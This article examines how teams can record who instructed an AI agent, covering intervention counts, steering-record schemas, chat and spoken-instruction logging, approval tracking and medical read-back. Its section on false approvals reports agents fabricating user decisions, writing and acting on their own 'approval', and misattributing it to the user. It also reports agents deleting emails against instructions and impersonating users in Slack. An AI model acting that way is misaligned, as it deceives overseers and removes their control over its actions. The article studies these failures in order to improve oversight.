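| Reports from worker agents | 142 |
| Prompts that Konrad typed | 40 |
| Slash commands, such as a login | 6 |
| Output from loading skills | 2 |
| Redacted entries | 2 |

The software delivered each worker's report to the lead agent as a user message. The lead agent took 1,026 turns, or about 26 per typed prompt. Someone who counted every "user" entry as a human message would get about 5 turns per message and think Konrad had supervised the agent almost five times as closely as he did. Each report came in a wrapper that named the worker, so an analyst who knew about the wrapper could filter the reports out.

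The 40 is not quite right either. Konrad lists a redacted message, in which he vented about the agent's identity, among the prompts that changed the project's direction. He also lists a redacted piece of venting, apparently the same message, among the entries that were not typed prompts. If so, his total leaves out a message he typed. That message led the agent to rewrite the project's history so that 74 commits, or saved changes, carried Konrad's name. A later reader could easily overestimate how much of the code he wrote himself.

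Konrad's breakdown also shows that the number of interventions is a poor measure of their influence, because a prompt that redirects the project counts the same as one asking for its status. He judged that 8 of his prompts changed the project's direction and that about 10 only asked for its status. In one of the 8, he told the lead agent to stop relying on him and continue by itself until everything was finished. Eight rounds of work followed without another intervention.

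Approvals pose a related problem, because a person's click may not reflect their own decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. They would have made some of those choices anyway, so the agents' influence was smaller than the figure suggests. Still, a log of such a trial would record every choice as a person's.

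### Who set the goal

Counting interventions can't show whether a person or an agent decided what the work was for. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this directly in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*. Their method, CoTrace, uses language models to break the goals in a conversation into requirements, the smallest conditions that someone could check separately. It then traces each requirement to the messages that introduced or influenced it.

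In 638 real conversations with chatbots, people did between 75% and 89% of the goal-shaping, depending on the kind of task. The models' share was larger for specific requirements than for overall aims. Kim and colleagues then compared the chatbots with more autonomous agents, using a second set of logs:

| Task | Requirements from the chatbot | Requirements from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Academic writing | 33% | 5% |
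| Data analysis | 47% | 6% |
| Planning | 38% | 18% |

The agents could act more independently, but they contributed a smaller share of the requirements. The two sets of logs came from different systems, so autonomy may explain only part of the difference. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat hours of unaided work as evidence that an agent chose its own aims.

Like any method that works from a log, CoTrace would miss Ruth's spoken remark. An alternative is to ask the people involved, as OpenAI did for its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra models. According to iXBT, OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of the main ideas. Researchers who worked on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said it had suggested important ideas.

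Such answers can reveal influence that no log contains, but people are poor judges of their own contribution. When Kim and colleagues showed ten participants an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what changed by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, raises a similar concern about a staff survey in an Anthropic risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

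### Papers that list their interventions

Some researchers publish a list of what people did. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) describes one agent assigned to improve the design of an image-recognition model. Over about ten weeks, the agent proposed, coded and judged roughly a hundred experiments. The paper's nine-entry record of human interventions, which it describes as complete, includes the original research brief, access to scientific literature, a request for structural ideas when progress had stalled, and the decision to stop.

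Safdar and Saadeldin say that the agent made all the tactical decisions, including which hypothesis to test next. But before the last phase, they gave it five example directions, and it then tested adaptations of all five. They acknowledge that the examples shaped the direction of the research. If they had not reported the examples, a reader would have credited the agent with finding those directions by itself.

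The list also shows why interventions per task can be a misleading measure. Most of the nine interventions changed the brief or the agent's tools, and these changes applied to every experiment that followed. The menu alone influenced a whole phase of the work. Dividing nine interventions by a hundred experiments ignores these lasting effects. It gives 0.09 interventions per experiment, and the Poisson formula would then count 91% of the experiments as unaided.

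Even the number nine depends on how one counts. It would be seven without the original brief and the decision to stop. The entry with the menu also includes a demand for bolder hypotheses and an instruction that the agent must assess each idea's novelty, so someone else might have counted that entry as three.

A reader can check such a list only in part. The paper's table gives the phase of each intervention, but no exact dates or names. The text mentions "occasional corrections of autonomy failures", while the table labels only one entry as a reliability repair. The two may be consistent, because a later instruction to reread the whole research log could be another such correction. If the team kept every version of the brief, an outsider could compare the versions with the table and find any amendments the table omits. This would not show who thought of an amendment, or whether someone gave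 the agent a hint by another route.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes that mathematicians publish "human-AI interaction cards" with results that AI helped to produce. A common format would make papers easier to compare. But the people who fill in a card have an interest in how autonomous the result looks, and they may forget things. A card is easier to trust if it comes with the underlying records. Konrad's account points to such records, in a file with all 192 entries and their times.

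Companies are less likely to publish such files, because their agents' sessions contain trade secrets. Pistillo and colleagues want independent assessors to examine the companies' figures instead. METR did something like this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR concluded that AI was speeding up research mainly by helping researchers, and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without them. Pistillo and colleagues report that most of the decisive evidence in the assessment was redacted, so the public has to take much of this on trust.

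## What a record of a human instruction should contain

Safdar and Saadeldin's list of nine interventions shows that people guided their agent, but it names nobody and gives no exact dates. A steering record should let a reader trace an instruction from the person who gave it to the results it changed. Several recent proposals for agent logs cover parts of this, and the schema below combines them.

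| Field | What it contains | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Person and role | Who gave the instruction, in what capacity, and who passed it on | Whose decision it was |
| Time | When the person gave it, when someone wrote it down, and when it reached the agent | Which results came before it |
| Channel | Typed prompt, chat, speech, file edit or approval button, and any relay | Where to look for the original |
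| Original words or diff | The exact message, or the text that an edit removed and added | Whether the interpretation is right |
| Interpreted instruction | What the agent had to do differently, and who wrote this interpretation | What the agent was aiming at |
| Authority | The role, rule or delegation that entitled the person to give it | Whether it was legitimate |
| Affected agent and session | An identifier for every run that received it | How far it spread |
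| Resulting changes | The edits, tool calls and results that followed from it | Whether it made a difference |
| Later reversal | Who withdrew or replaced it and when, or a dated note that nobody has | Whether it still applies |

Existing formats tend to describe people best when they approve something. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed audit-trail design for agents, stores the approver's identity, the time, and the prompt the approver saw. The prompt is worth keeping because a "yes" means little without the question. But the design's "who asked whom" field covers requests between agents, not requests from people. According to *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026), provenance standards in general also organise their records around model calls and agent actions and leave out the user's side of the exchange.

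Each instruction needs its own entry for authority because authority can change during a run. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) puts the chain of delegation in an "envelope" that the system writes once, at the start. In Ruth and Imre's project, the envelope would include Imre's authority at 09:00 but not the new objective that Ruth set five hours later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further, recording the source of an instruction, who adopted the decision and what override was available. One of its examples gives "retrieved content" as the source. That label would also be correct for the tracker entry that Imre rewrote, but it describes how the text reached the agent and doesn't identify Ruth.

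A steering record should require a stable agent identifier. One edit to a shared file can redirect many agents at once, and without identifiers nobody can list the runs that the instruction affected. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) makes this identifier optional in its session log.

A partly filled record can still mislead. Nian and colleagues distinguish coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in a log, from fidelity, the share of required fields preserved for each action. The original log included Ruth's change of objective, but with a fidelity of one third. The investigator could see which session it affected, what the new ranking rule was and what the agent did next, but the other six of the nine fields were missing or wrong. A hash chain can reveal later tampering with an entry, but it cannot fill in missing fields.

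### The spoken remark, written out

With some invented details, a complete record of Ruth's remark about cost might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person and role | Ruth, project lead. Relayed by Imre, who operates the agent |
| Time | Spoken at 14:00, written down at 14:04, read by the agent at 14:20 |
| Channel | Project call, then the team's task tracker |
| Original words or diff | Ruth: "Cost matters more than accuracy now, we'll be running this every week." Tracker: "most accurate first" became "cheapest first" |
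| Interpreted instruction | Rank the methods by cost alone. Written by Imre, not yet confirmed by Ruth |
| Authority | Ruth decides the project's aims. Imre may edit the tracker on her instruction |
| Affected agent and session | The deduplication agent, in the session that began at 09:00. No other agent reads this entry |
| Resulting changes | The tracker edit, the agent's reading of it at 14:20, the final ranking and the recommendation |
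| Later reversal | None as of 18:00 |

The last entry has a time because an empty field is ambiguous. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the same ambiguity in their measure of coverage, which cannot distinguish a step that never happened from one that nobody recorded. If Ruth changes her mind the next morning, Imre should write a new record that refers to this one and leave the old text unchanged. Otherwise, a reader who finds only the new rule will not understand the results from the afternoon when the agent worked under the old one.

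The record of a reversal should also link to the affected work. *Atlas* (2026), which concerns how researchers make sense of long agent runs, argues that a strictly chronological log leaves the reader to work out how choices relate and what followed from them. It suggests a branching display that separates the directions an agent pursued, rejected and deferred, and links each choice to the resulting files.

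### Why the original words and the interpretation both matter

The record suggests why the recommended method often failed. Suppose the cheapest method cost $9 a run and found 71% of duplicates, while the next cheapest cost $12 and found 94%. Imre's rule picked the $9 method. But Ruth had said that cost mattered *more* than accuracy, not that accuracy didn't matter, and she might well have preferred to pay the extra $3. The investigator can see the discrepancy by comparing two lines of the record, and then ask Ruth what she meant.

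She would probably have missed it with only the quotation or only Imre's interpretation. If Imre had recorded just his interpretation under Ruth's name, Ruth would appear to have ordered a ranking by cost alone. With only the quotation, the investigator would have to guess how he had turned it into a rule.

She should also compare the interpretation with the diff, and the diff with what the agent did next. Imre could have understood Ruth correctly but typed the wrong thing, or the agent could have misread a correct entry.

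The original words often contain a reason that the interpretation leaves out. At 12:10, Ruth told Imre in chat to exclude the news collection because its licence had lapsed. "Exclude the news collection" would be an accurate summary, but someone who read only that would not know to restore the collection when the company renewed the licence.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) describes software that keeps both versions for personal assistants. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of what the user and the assistant have agreed. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, its scope, the previous arrangement, the supporting evidence and a status such as confirmed, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's proposals stay pending until the user accepts them, and the model may record a restriction only if the user stated it. A similar rule would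 have kept the word "alone" out of Imre's entry.

Before the assistant does anything with outside effects, a gate checks the action against the ledger. If the action passes, the software retrieves six relevant exchanges from the original conversation for a second check. This makes sense because the model that wrote the ledger may have misunderstood the user, and a gate that used only the ledger would enforce the mistake. The protection is incomplete because the action goes ahead if the gate itself fails.

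### Putting human instructions in the agents' own records

A steering record kept in a separate file is easy for agents and later readers to overlook. *MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system for computational materials science that avoids this by having human interventions update the same persistent record that holds its goals, plans, experiments, failures and scientific claims. The agents then continue from the changed state without restarting. Because the software rebuilds each agent's context from this record, an instruction can persist after the conversation that contained it has dropped out of the model's memory.

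People may intervene only by sending a guidance message or by approving or rejecting a proposal, not by editing files directly or steering the agents off the record. A prefix marks each guidance message as coming from a supervisor, and the main research agent must treat the message as authoritative and briefly state what it changed in response. Readers of the record can then compare the agent's interpretation with the original message, and the sender has to do almost no extra work. But the prefix identifies only the sender's role, so a team with several supervisors would still need to record names.

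Fei and colleagues sort interventions into seven categories, which they applied to a multi-week study of copper–zinc alloys:

| Category | What the person does | Number in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Initial specification | Sets the question, scope, constraints or resources | 1 |
| Domain clarification | Supplies missing scientific information | None listed |
| Local correction | Fixes a simulation setup, configuration or analysis | 3 |
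| Goal steering | Reprioritises, refines or redefines the goal | 2 |
| Method constraint | Requires or forbids a method | 1 |
| Auditor escalation | Resolves a question that the system cannot settle, including approvals at decision points | 9 |
| Termination decision | Stops or redirects the research | None listed |

The categories make the count of 16 more informative. The four corrections and method constraints became reusable skills, so they continue to affect the agents' work after the study. Some of the nine approvals had large scientific consequences, such as accepting 29 of the 50 main calculations, which had reached a stable energy without meeting the strict convergence criterion.

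Categories cannot replace the other fields, though. Fei and colleagues list the decision to widen the study from chemical intermediates to the combined effect of intermediates and crystal facets as a human intervention. Elsewhere, they say MatHarness made the same change in response to evidence. Both descriptions could be true if the system proposed the change and a person approved it, but the list does not distinguish between proposing a change and deciding to make it.

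The list also includes a human decision to split the results into two papers. Someone or something later merged the drafts, and the final manuscript still refers to a "companion study" that is the system's own earlier draft. The merger has no entry in the list, so a reader can't tell whether a human or an agent reversed the split. If an agent did, the list of human interventions is complete, but the reversal still needs a record.

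### Reconstructing decisions from full transcripts

Filling in nine fields takes effort, so a team might hope to keep complete transcripts and work out the decisions later. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, tried this in real experiments at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, an X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Over three sessions and more than 50 active hours, one scientist and a team of agents, VISION-CC, mapped films of nanocrystals by measuring how the films scattered X-rays, using each result to choose where to measure next.

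The agents ran on Claude Code. A "Team Lead" turned the scientist's requests into tasks for four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement with a statistical model, and produced reports and plots. The software kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves. Afterwards, an audit pipeline reconstructed the decisions in five steps:

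1. Two model raters labelled each message as an idea, decision, finding, correction, question, status report or something else, without seeing who had sent it.
2. Two further passes extracted individual events from the messages that might contain ideas, decisions, findings or corrections. If only one pass found an event, two of three verifiers had to confirm it.
3. The pipeline linked each decision to the ideas and evidence behind it. It linked each correction to the wrong claim, to the message that caught the error and to any message that reported a fix.
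4. It searched forward from each idea for the message that settled it, and from each settlement for a later reversal.
5. It linked decisions to the file edits that implemented them, and edits to the findings they produced.

The results show how poorly the volume of text measures a person's influence:

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist's share of tokens (units of text) | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
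| Scientist's share of messages | 19% | 16% | 17% |
| Scientist's share of decisions | 38% | 31% | 35% |
| Scientist's decisions | 178 | 216 | 163 |
| Of these, linked to a code edit | 63 | 84 | 79 |

The scientist wrote about 18,000 of the 6.6 million tokens but made around a third of the decisions. The scientist's share of ideas also depends on whether one counts messages or separate ideas. In the third session, the scientist sent 58% of the messages that were mainly ideas but contributed only 21% of the separate ideas. The Team Lead sent only 42 messages that were mainly ideas, but its messages contained 283 separate ideas in total.

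The pipeline linked 226 of the scientist's 557 decisions to edits. The other 331 may also have had an effect, since some presumably needed no code and the pipeline may have missed the edits that implemented others.

"Resulting changes" should include what happened as well as what someone configured, as one of the worked examples shows. The scientist wanted the instrument to be able to move in steps as small as 0.01 mm, and the Team Lead confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and the agent that chose them corrected its code. A record that ended with the Team Lead's confirmation would have misstated the instruction's effect.

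Timing matters for a similar reason. For 23 changes to the running experiment, the first measurement under the new configuration came a median of 22 minutes after the scientist's request and 12 minutes after the final go-ahead. Someone who dated a change from the request would assign some measurements to the wrong configuration.

### How reliable the reconstruction is

Luthra and colleagues tested their labels with Cohen's κ, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

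κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items the raters agree on and *p*ₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. One human annotator and the pipeline agreed on the intent of 53% of 60 messages, compared with about 16% expected by chance, so κ was 0.44. The other annotator's κ with the pipeline was 0.48, and the two annotators' κ with each other was 0.47. The pipeline therefore labelled intent about as consistently as a person would, on a sample that deliberately included 17 hard cases. But the categories are vague enough that people often disagree about whether a message is an idea or a decision, and that distinction is important for establishing who decided.

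A whole chain is harder to get right than a single link, because every link has to be right, including who gets the credit. If each link in a four-link chain is independently right 90% of the time, only 66% of chains will be entirely right. A human annotator confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains (86%) and 8 of 13 randomly chosen decision chains (62%). With only 13 decision chains, the 95% confidence interval for that 62% is about 36% to 82%.

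Two OpenAI models confirmed higher shares, 84% and 87%, of a much larger sample of decision chains. But the annotator rejected eight chains across the two small samples, and the published counts imply that one model accepted all eight and the other seven. Luthra and colleagues check their main findings by keeping only the chains that both models confirmed, a filter that would have removed just one of the eight. Although the annotator may have been wrong about some of them, the models evidently miss the kinds of error that this person saw.

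The checks could also be more independent. The pipeline's paired raters were the same Claude model with differently worded prompts, so their close agreement (κ of at least 0.86) mainly shows that the model was consistent. The paper identifies the human annotators only by initials, which match those of its first and last authors.

Luthra and colleagues say that individual labels and links are uncertain and that their findings rest on aggregate shares. This is reasonable for a study of how people and agents divide their work, where some errors may cancel out. An investigator who wants to know who authorised a particular change cannot average over hundreds of decisions, so for her the reconstructed chain is only a guide to which messages to read.

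The hardest parts of Ruth and Imre's case also don't arise in the study. It has only one scientist, so "the human" identifies the person, and there is little doubt about authority. If Ruth had phoned her instructions to that scientist, the pipeline would have credited the scientist with them, because it assigns an idea to the message in which it first appears.

Even these unusually full transcripts had gaps. The pipeline linked only the file edits that an agent made with its own editing tools, so a chain would omit any change the scientist made in an ordinary text editor. The scientist could also type commands directly into the instrument's control software, outside the transcripts. For the first session, no log recorded the model's reasoning effort setting, which could affect every answer it gave.

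### What nobody can recover afterwards

Weaker records lose much more. Luthra and colleagues cite Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond FAIR Data*, as evidence that nobody can fully recover the reasons for decisions in retrospect. Kalinin and colleagues analysed about 118,000 timestamped events, dated 2023 to 2026, from a microscope that scans surfaces with a fine tip. They could reconstruct working sessions, probable changes of the tip and typical sequences of actions. But at every level, the archive contained the instrument's actions and their results, not the judgement in between.

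Their clearest example is the "retry", in which the instrument scans the same area again with different settings. In the sessions they took to be manual, retries made up 18.8% of measurements and 31.8% of measuring time. Someone presumably looked at each image, found it unsatisfactory and changed a setting, but the files don't record what was wrong with the image or why that setting seemed likely to help.

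The logs also don't show whether a person, a script, an optimiser or an agent was in control. More than half of the measuring time fell outside 08:00 to 18:00, which suggests that much of the work was unattended. Kalinin and colleagues had to separate manual from automatic sessions by their timing, a method that proved unreliable on Moltbook. They want future instruments to record the source of control for every action, along with any human override.

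This is strong evidence about saved instrument files and weaker evidence about transcripts, which often include people's reasons. The scientist at Brookhaven wrote that one measurement seemed to have an extra peak, and the pipeline could trace that remark to the analysis it prompted. But a transcript contains only the reasons people chose to write down. When Imre told the agent to leave out crashed runs, he gave no reason, and a month later he may not remember one.

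Asking for a reason every time would be a heavy burden. The scientist made 557 decisions in a little over 50 hours, or about 11 an hour, so spending one minute on each record would take nearly a fifth of the working time. Kalinin and colleagues accept that nobody should have to describe every turn of a knob. Software can fill in the time, channel, session and exact text of a typed instruction, and can look up the person's role. People could then confirm the interpretation and add a sentence about why only for the few decisions that change an aim, a method or a standard of evidence.

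## Logging chat messages and spoken instructions

Ruth used a private chat message to drop the news collection and a call to put cost ahead of accuracy, so neither instruction passed through the harness. To record such instructions, a team must either connect its chat service and calls to the log or ask people to repeat the instructions somewhere that is already connected. Chat is easier to connect than calls because a message has a sender, a time and exact words.

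### Where the trail of a chat message breaks

An investigator who begins with the agent's failed attempt to open the news folder has to work backwards to find out who moved the folder, what prompted him to move it, and why Ruth wanted it gone. She could get stuck at any of these steps.

Ruth's message was private, so a program that collects messages from the project's shared channels would miss it. Anthropic's *Turning conversation into knowledge*, an interview with Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, warns that agents can't see decisions in direct messages and that these decisions stay lost to the organisation.

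Imre then acted on the message without mentioning Ruth. If he had typed "drop the news collection" into the agent's prompt box, the log would have been tidier but more misleading, because it would have recorded a clear instruction under the wrong person's name.

The message may also change or disappear. If Ruth later edits it to say that the licence has lapsed "until March", a record that only links to it will lead to words that Imre never saw. If the company deletes private messages after two weeks, an investigator looking for it a month later won't find it. The record therefore needs its own copy of the text as it stood when someone acted on it.

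That copy should be stored where the agent can't change it. Tests in *CONTRA* (2026) showed that an agent connected to Slack could delete messages, edit a colleague's message and impersonate users. An agent can also lose an instruction by accident. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* describes how Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting. Her inbox was so large that the agent lost the instruction and began deleting her emails. A separate copy of the instruction would not have saved the emails, but it would have shown that she had forbidden the agent to delete them without confirmation.

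Some chat instructions contain no words. In DeLanghe's channel, an emoji reaction adds an item to a list and an agent picks up the task. If Ruth reacts with a tick, the log should include the message she reacted to, because the tick alone doesn't show what she wanted done. A text message may also contain wording the sender didn't write. Slack's *Developing an agent* says that an app receives the same event whether a person typed a message or clicked a suggested prompt. The log should therefore include the prompts on offer, or a reader may attribute a developer's wording to Ruth.

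### ChatOps

Software teams ran operations through chat long before they had AI agents. In *ChatOps*, a practice that GitHub popularised in the early 2010s, engineers type commands to a bot in a shared channel. Someone might write "deploy version 12 to the test server", and the bot does it and posts the result underneath. Everyone in the channel can see who asked for what and whether it worked. The team gets this record without extra effort, because engineers run commands by typing them in the channel.

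An agent has to interpret ordinary language, often from a discussion in which several people disagree, whereas a ChatOps bot accepts a fixed set of commands whose meanings leave little doubt. A shared channel preserves the discussion, but a reader would still need to know how the agent understood it.

DeLanghe recommends public channels by default for work with agents. She thinks that once sensitive material has its own place, people use private messages mainly because they dislike others seeing their unfinished work, not because they want secrecy. She sells a chat product and is drawing on experience rather than measurement, but her explanation fits Ruth, who had nothing to hide. A team that wants Ruth's instructions in the channel should make it easy to post them there half-formed.

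Even a team that does most of its steering in chat will do some of it elsewhere. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers interact with six agents over two weeks, mainly through the chat service Discord, and published the full log of those conversations. When they could not fix a setup problem through chat, they sent separate coding agents to work directly on the agent's machine, and they installed some software by hand. The Discord log shows this work only where a participant happened to mention it.

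### From a message to a steering record

Suppose that Ruth posts her instruction in a project channel that the agent can read. A small program, which we can call a bridge, could turn it into a steering record as follows:

1. The chat service sends the bridge an event for the new message. In Slack, this contains the text, the sender's user ID, the channel and a timestamp that identifies the thread.
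2. The bridge checks that the event came from the chat service, typically by recomputing a signature with a secret that they share. It then looks up the user ID in a staff directory to find Ruth's name and role.
3. It works out which agent session the thread belongs to.
4. It saves the original message outside the agent's reach and beyond the chat service's retention limit. If Ruth edits or deletes the message, the bridge adds a new entry and leaves the old one alone.
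5. It writes a steering record with the nine fields from the schema above and marks the agent's interpretation as unconfirmed.
6. It posts the interpretation in the thread: "I will stop using the news collection and compare the methods on the other two. Is that right?" Ruth clicks a button, and the bridge records her answer before the agent acts.

CNOE's *Research* (2026), a design document from an open-source community that builds tools for software platform teams, has a simple method for the third step. Its Slack bot calculates the session's identifier from the thread:

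session ID = UUIDv5(*N*, *t*)

Here *t* is the timestamp of the thread, *N* is a fixed value that the bot uses for all Slack threads, and UUIDv5 is a standard function that converts the two into a fixed-length identifier. The same thread always produces the same identifier, so if Ruth adds a correction the next day, it will reach the same session even if the bot has restarted. CNOE rejected random identifiers held in a cache because a restart would erase them.

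An investigator can't reverse this calculation to get from a session to its thread, so the steering record should contain both. It should also contain the channel, because CNOE's formula would give the same identifier to two threads that began at the same instant in different channels. This is very unlikely, since Slack's timestamps go down to millionths of a second, but adding the channel to the calculation would rule it out.

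More seriously, the identifier does not show who sent a message. The bot's request to the agent contains the message, the conversation ID, the agent ID and an optional tracing ID, but has no field for the sender. The bot also authenticates with its own service credentials. If Ruth and Imre both write in the thread, the agent's log alone won't show which of them sent each message, even though the bot received each sender's ID from Slack. The bridge must save that ID before passing the message on.

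Slack's *Governance and trust*, a guide for people who build agents, recommends logging who triggered a request, which channels the agent accessed, what it did and which model it used. The measurements it suggests for each response include a user ID and tool names. The user ID would identify Ruth if she asked the agent directly, but the measurements don't include her request or her authority to make it.

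We also can't tell from the thread's identifier what the agent read. According to Slack, an app can fetch earlier messages in a thread and choose which to include in the model's prompt. If Imre had replied "but keep the sports pages, we own those" and the app left his reply out, someone reading the thread later could think the agent had ignored him. The bridge should therefore record which messages the agent received. It should also log the event that Slack sends when someone presses an agent's stop button.

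None of this captures the message Ruth sent, which was private. Imre could forward it to the bridge, preferably as a link that lets the bridge fetch the original with Ruth's permission. If he pastes the text instead, the record should mark it as his copy until Ruth confirms it.

### When an agent or an impostor claims approval

A confirmation has little value if someone else can give it in Ruth's name. In one of the case studies by Shapira and colleagues, who warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority, an impostor copied the display name of an agent's owner. Users can often choose their own display names, so the bridge should check the user ID, which the chat service assigns. The ID is stronger evidence, but it identifies only an account, so a colleague who sits down at Ruth's unlocked laptop could still confirm in her name.

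Agents also make false claims of approval. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, describes a coding agent that was supposed to interview its user and save the answers in a file of decisions that other agents would treat as settled. The tool for asking questions was broken, and all sixteen calls returned an acknowledgement but no answer. After each call, the agent named a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It wrote these choices into the file, saved the file to the project's history and presented a summary of the "decisions captured".

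The user asked why nobody had asked them any questions, and the agent admitted that it had made up the answers. The harm was small because the user caught the problem and the file was reverted. But an investigator with only the file would have found a clear list of human decisions, neater than most genuine records. The empty replies in the transcript showed that the human had made none of those decisions.

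Dwyer, in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, reports a more direct way the same confusion can arise. He asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It found them, then wrote to itself: "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors and, when Dwyer challenged it, replied that he had written the message.

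In a follow-up, *Claude mixes up who said what*, Dwyer (2026) argues that this bug is different from hallucination or a lack of permission limits. A rule that the agent may publish only on request would not have stopped it, because the agent mistook its own sentence for a request. A language model receives the whole conversation as one stream of text, with markers to show who is speaking, and it can misattribute a passage. The harness can more reliably identify which text came from the keyboard, so the record of who spoke should come from the harness and not from the agent's recollection.

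The rate of false approvals is hard to estimate. Transluce used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe "overselling" in 1.8% of them. The study's conclusion describes these as cases in which agents fabricated human approval or claimed that a review had passed before it finished. But the judge's instructions also cover invented test results and other false reports of success, so false approvals are probably only part of the 1.8%.

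The remedy is to keep the agent from writing the approval record. Analysi, a system for investigating security alerts, does this. According to its *Human-in-the-loop*, the agent's script pauses when it needs a decision, and separate software posts the question to Slack. When an analyst clicks a button, that software uses the message's timestamp and channel to match the click to the question. It stores the answer, the Slack user who clicked and the time, and only then restarts the script with the answer. If nobody answers within four hours, the question expires and the run fails. Under these rules, the interviewing agent would have stopped at the first unanswered question and could not have invented answers to the other fifteen.

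Other systems store less about the person. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-loop (HITL) review for agents* describes a review screen in a widely used program for scheduling data jobs, and CNOE's bot can pause for a form:

| | Analysi | Apache Airflow | CNOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The question and its buttons | The agent's output | A prompt and a form |
| What the system keeps or passes on | The chosen answer | Approval, rejection or a request for changes, with any feedback | The values in the form |
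| Who answered | The Slack user who clicked | Not among the listed fields | Not in the request that restarts the agent |
| If the person gives no answer | The question expires and the run fails | The task fails if the team has set a time limit | Dismissing the form sends a sentence saying that the user provided no values |

Airflow's record is good for following how an output changed, because it keeps the feedback from every round. But it labels the reviewer only as "human", so an investigator could not tell from it whether Ruth or Imre had approved the final version.

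A record like Analysi's shows which account gave which answer to which question, and when. If an agent claims that Ruth approved something and there is no matching entry, the claim is unsupported. But a matching entry does not show that she was entitled to approve it. Analysi can post a question to a whole channel, and its documentation describes no check on the role of the person who clicks. To verify that the person was entitled to answer, the bridge would have to compare the user ID with a list of people who may decide that kind of question.

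An old permission also doesn't show that someone approved a new task. Fortune (2026) describes this form of the attribution gap in payment agents, which may present a valid access token based on a permission granted weeks earlier. Slack suggests offering users "Always allow", "Allow once" and "Deny", and dropping the confirmation for anything they always allow. This saves users a lot of clicking, but an action in June may rely on permission given in March. The record of the June action should cite that permission, with its date and scope.

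We also need to know what the person understood. The Transluce study has a sensible test for cases where an agent skips a check on its work. A short "go ahead" counts as permission if the agent has just told the user about the check and proposed to skip it, but "just get it done" does not. The same test would work for approvals in general, as long as the record includes the question the person was answering.

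### From a spoken remark to a steering record

Ruth's remark on the 14:00 call had no text, user ID or thread. To log it automatically, software would have to record the call and then complete several steps, each of which can fail.

Logging a spoken instruction would start with transcribing the audio. Ruth said that cost now matters more than accuracy. If the software transcribes this as "cost now matters no more than accuracy", the added "no" removes her instruction, but the sentence still makes sense. A fluent transcript can be wrong, so the team should keep the audio at least until Ruth has confirmed the instruction.

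The software would then have to identify the speaker. This is fairly easy when everyone joins from their own account, since each voice arrives separately. When several people share a microphone in a meeting room, the software has to separate the voices and match each one to a name. A mistake here would be worse than a misspelt word, because it could attribute Ruth's decision to someone who has no authority to change the objective.

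Next, it would have to pick out the instructions. People think aloud on calls, so a remark like "maybe we should forget about accuracy altogether" could be an order, a joke or a complaint. A language model can suggest which sentences were instructions, but the speaker knows best what she meant.

The agent should therefore read the instruction back and wait for Ruth's answer. If it only repeated her words, she could catch a mishearing but not a misinterpretation. Imre heard her correctly and still wrote a rule that ranked the methods by cost alone. The agent should instead state what it will do as a result: "I will recommend the cheapest method, however many duplicates it misses. Is that right?" Ruth would probably have said no. She should answer through a channel that identifies her, such as a button in the project's chat, so that the record doesn't depend on a second transcription.

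The question also has to reach Ruth. If Imre checks his understanding with her and the agent then checks its understanding with Imre, both checks can succeed and the agent's final rule can still differ from what Ruth wanted.

### Read-back in medicine

Hospitals have used read-back for decades because a misheard dose or test result can kill a patient. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger et al., 2004) reports a test of the practice at three health care organisations. Laboratory staff telephoned urgent results to whoever was caring for the patient and required that person to repeat the message. They detected 29 errors in 822 calls, or about one in every 28.

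This is good evidence that people mishear important information even when both sides are trained and paying attention, and that a few seconds of repetition can expose the mistake. It is weaker evidence about how many mistakes remain, because the 29 would not include an error that both people missed. The calls also conveyed test results rather than orders. An order can be more ambiguous than a potassium level, so just repeating it may catch a smaller share of the errors.

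If spoken instructions to agents had the same 3.5% error rate, a team that gave 20 a week would have about an even chance of at least one error each week (1 − 0.965²⁰ ≈ 0.51). The real rate could be lower, because a call about a research project is usually calmer than a hospital ward, or higher, because its instructions are vaguer.

Relias Media's *Complying with JCAHO's read-back requirement* explains that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, promoted read-back in its 2004 safety goals. The practice later became routine in at least some places. *Critical insights*, a study of a haematology laboratory, cites a survey of 121 institutions in which 96% of calls about critical results included a read-back. So people will adopt the habit when the occasion is well defined and an outside body expects it. It is less certain that engineers would do the same for instructions to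 an agent, where neither condition holds.

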